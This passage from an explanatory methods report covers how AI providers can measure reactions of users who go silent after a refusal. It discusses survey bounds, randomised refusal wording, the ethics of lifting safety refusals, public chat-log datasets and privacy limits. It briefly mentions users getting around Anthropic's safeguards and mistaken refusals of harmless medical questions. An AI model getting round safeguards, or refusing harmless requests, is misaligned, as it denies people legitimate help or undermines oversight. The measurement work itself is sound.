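Silent users may ignore a survey as well. If the provider asked all 8,000 silent users in the terse group and only a quarter answered, it would have 2,000 new reactions but still know nothing about the other 6,000. Coppock and colleagues therefore combine double sampling with worst-case bounds. The table assumes that 80% of those who answer are dissatisfied, and it leaves out sampling error.

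| Invented example: survey of silent users after terse refusals | Answers | Possible dissatisfaction among all refused users | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 0 | 10–90% | 80 points |
| Ask all 8,000, and a quarter answer | 2,000 | 26–86% | 60 points |
| Ask 400 at random, and 72% answer | 288 | 56–78% | 22 points |
| Ask 400 at random, and all answer | 400 | 74% | 0 points |

The 288 answers are more useful than the 2,000 because they leave a smaller share of silent users unknown. A provider with a fixed budget should therefore contact fewer people and try harder to reach each one.

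The 72% response rate comes from an experiment that Coppock and colleagues ran on how news stories affect people's views of political polarisation. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not complete a second survey that paid $1. The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 536 and offered them $4, and 72 answered. With these answers, the worst-case bounds for the effect narrowed from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57] on an outcome scale from 0 to 6. The bounds still included zero, so even a successful follow-up survey may not show which treatment is better.

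In the invented example, about three-quarters of the silent users contacted in each group must answer before the bounds can show that explained refusals leave fewer people dissatisfied. The provider would need a slightly higher rate to allow for sampling error. These participants had already agreed to take part in a study, so a chat provider would probably find it harder to reach 72%.

### Designing the survey

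Double sampling assumes that people answer later as they would have at first, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. This may not hold for refusals, since someone can be angry at first and accept the decision the next day. A payment could also make people's answers more generous. The provider can test for change by asking a random half of the sample after an hour and the other half after a day. If the answers differ, the provider should state which delay its estimate refers to.

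Measuring repliers and silent users differently can also create a false difference between them. Analysts infer repliers' reactions from their messages but ask silent users directly. Suppose 50% of terse repliers seem dissatisfied from their messages, but 65% say they are when asked. Part of the apparent gap between repliers and silent users would then come from the change of method. The provider can avoid this by asking a random sample of repliers the same question.

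The provider also needs a way to reach people. It can email or notify account holders, but a website with anonymous users can ask only those who come back. Waiting for the next visit would miss everyone who stopped using the service, and these people may be the least satisfied. People who have opted out of contact should stay in the sample as unanswered cases, because dropping them would inflate the response rate.

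A short survey could ask:

- Did the refusal leave you dissatisfied?
- Did you think it was reasonable?
- Did you stop because of the refusal, or for another reason?
- Have you since found what you needed?

The third question identifies people who were interrupted.

An email that repeats the request could expose someone who asked about domestic violence and shares a computer with the person they fear. The message should refer only to a recent conversation and let the user sign in to see more. If the provider decides not to contact people whose requests suggest they are in crisis, it should report how many it left out and give separate bounds for them.

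### Randomly asking for feedback

A provider can also show a rating request to a random share of users when the AI refuses. It should choose these users before the refusal appears and log whether each user was selected, including those who left before the request loaded. If it logged only the users who saw the request, it would be comparing people who stayed with everyone who wasn't selected.

The rating request can serve as the exclusion restriction in a selection model only if it doesn't change how people feel about the refusal. To check this, the provider could later survey random samples of users who saw the request and users who didn't, including both repliers and silent users. If overall dissatisfaction clearly differed between the two groups, the request itself would have affected how users felt, and the analyst couldn't use it as the exclusion restriction.

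Asking for ratings carries little risk, but frequent requests annoy people. Amazon asked for feedback on 43 kinds of Alexa request at a sampling rate of 0.01%, and still collected 1.3 million data points. A smaller chat service would need a higher rate because refusals are only a fraction of its traffic. It could limit the burden by asking each person no more than once a month. It should also skip the question when it would seem callous, such as after a message about suicide.

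### Randomly varying the wording

To compare wordings, the provider should let the model decide whether to refuse and only then choose the wording at random, so that everyone in the experiment has made a request the model had already decided to refuse. Instructing the model in advance to be brief or to give reasons is easier, but the instruction may also change which requests it refuses. If the model refuses 5% of requests in one group and 6% in the other, the refused users may no longer be comparable. A provider that has to use instructions should compare the groups' refusal rates and analyse everyone who made a request, not just the users the model refused.

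It is better to assign a wording to each account than to each conversation. A user who retries in a new chat could otherwise see both versions, and their reaction to the second might depend on the first.

The provider can combine this experiment with double sampling. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, and the survey collects the reactions missing from the log.

Every wording tested should be truthful and include any safety information the user needs, such as an emergency number. The provider shouldn't insult people or make them feel guilty to see whether they reply. Earlier experiments found that people dislike bare refusals, so there is also little reason to introduce them where users already get explanations. Testing a new explanation against a bare refusal already in use is easier to justify, and the provider can end the test early if one version causes obvious distress.

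### Why removing a safety refusal is different

An experiment on wording changes only how the model refuses, so nobody receives anything the policy withholds. If the provider instead answered a random share of the requests it normally refuses, some people would get help with dangerous acts, which Kireyev calls an ethical burden.

Users' consent doesn't solve the problem, because the harm may fall on someone else. A person who asks how to track a former partner's phone might agree to join the experiment, but the former partner hasn't. Ending the experiment early also wouldn't take back instructions the AI had already given.

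The objection is much weaker when the refusal was probably a mistake. If reviewers agree that a type of medical question is harmless, the provider could begin answering it for a random half of users before extending the change to everyone. This would estimate the effect of refusing that type of question instead of answering it. For dangerous requests, the provider would have to rely on accidental variation in the model's behaviour, as Kireyev did, or on experiments in which participants only act out the request.

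Companies that build on another firm's model usually can't run such a trial, but they can add feedback buttons and survey their users.

### What outsiders can study

Researchers outside the AI companies have to work with what others release, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat or the summaries that Anthropic Insights produces.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | Anthropic Insights, 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
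| Text of conversations | Yes | Yes | No, only totals and descriptions of groups |
| Timestamps | No | Yes | One sampling window for each study |
| Linking one user's conversations | No | Roughly, by hashed address and browser details | No, each study draws a fresh sample |
| Contacting silent users | No | No | No |

Researchers using LMSYS-Chat-1M can't tell how long a user waited or whether the same person tried again in another chat. Zhao and colleagues list 210,479 users, so someone must have been able to tell users apart or estimate their number.

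Researchers can use WildChat to look for the same request from the same hashed IP address within an hour of a refusal, or to check whether the address appears again within 30 days. Browser details help identify the same user because they rarely change during a conversation, even when the address does. Shared networks and people who switch devices can still cause errors.

Kireyev used a restricted release of WildChat because the public one leaves out conversations that a moderation tool had flagged. A researcher who uses only the public version could therefore miss many of the refusals. Kireyev has published refusal labels and other derived data that researchers can join to the original conversations. For a new log, he estimates that labelling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

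Anthropic Insights covers people using a current commercial product, but researchers can't read the conversations to check the results. Anthropic had the outside groups test their questions on WildChat first, where they could compare the tool's answers with the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The sample also excluded business customers and people who reach Claude through other companies' products, so it can't show how those users react to refusals.

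Anthropic withheld or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it could hide some of the retries that a study of refusals needs to count. Across the three studies, the affected groups contained between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. Releasing a single total for such attempts, without describing the methods, would partly fill this gap.

### Fields that would reveal silent refusals

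Outside researchers could learn much more about silent users without reading any conversations. Anthropic Insights already lets them request fields that ordinary code computes, such as the number of user messages. If they also ask whether Claude refused, they can identify one group of silent users, those whose conversations contain a refusal and only one user message. These users must have stopped there, unless they edited the message or regenerated the response.

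This method misses people who stopped after a later refusal. A few more computed fields would cover them:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position of the last refusal | Final response, earlier response, none |
| User's next action after it | Text message, empty message, edit or regeneration, none |
| Time until that action | Under 1 minute, 1–30 minutes, over 30 minutes, none by the end of the log |
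| Next conversation from the same account | Within 1 day, 2–7 days, 8–30 days, none, too recent to tell |
| Rating of the refusal | Positive, negative, none given, buttons not shown |

A classifier would have to label the refusals, but code could fill in everything else from the log. Researchers could then compare reply rates and return rates across topics and types of refusal. They could also recalculate the Oxford group's link between refusals and pushback with silent users included in the denominator.

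The provider would need to release these fields as totals, because a row for each conversation could identify someone through an unusual combination of topic and time. Totals can still leak information. For example, if a provider reports 1,000 refusals on one topic, of which 860 got no follow-up message and 137 got a text message, and hides the third category for being too small, anyone can subtract to find that it contains three conversations. Anthropic describes this problem and doesn't consider it a privacy harm unless the number reveals something about an identifiable person or group. Merging small categories before publication would prevent this subtraction.

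Minimum group sizes make rare kinds of refusal harder to study. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, although they couldn't identify any user. With higher minimums, a provider may have to combine several months of data before it can publish anything about topics such as refused questions on drug doses.

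### How much linking is worth the risk

Linking a person's conversations shows whether they retried, returned or left for good, but it also builds a history that could reveal who they are. A history of refusals is especially sensitive because it might include questions about suicide, abuse or a crime, which the person may have asked for innocent reasons.

Anthropic uses a new random sample and time window for each study, which it considers a protection because combining studies then becomes an ineffective way to identify people. It says it would have to reconsider the risk if it supported research that follows users over time. This sampling also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a user came back after a refusal.

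WildChat made a different trade-off. Its users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their data before they could chat. Zhao and colleagues removed names and other personal details but acknowledge that researchers could still link a user's conversations. The users' consent may not cover every later use of the data, since Kireyev notes that they didn't specifically anticipate research like his.

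For most questions about silent users, the provider can link each refusal to the account's later activity itself and release only the totals. Its code would check whether the account came back within seven days, add a "yes" or "no" to the totals, and discard the link. Outsiders would learn the return rate after each type of refusal without seeing anyone's history. They would have to trust the code, so the provider should publish it and let an independent auditor run it on the real log.

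The provider can also limit how long it can connect a user's visits. A random identifier that changes every 30 days would be enough to study whether users return within a week, although the analyst would have to leave out refusals from the last seven days before each change. It wouldn't show whether someone who gave up in March came back in June. To learn that, researchers could follow volunteers, but people willing to share months of conversations may react to refusals differently from those who aren't.
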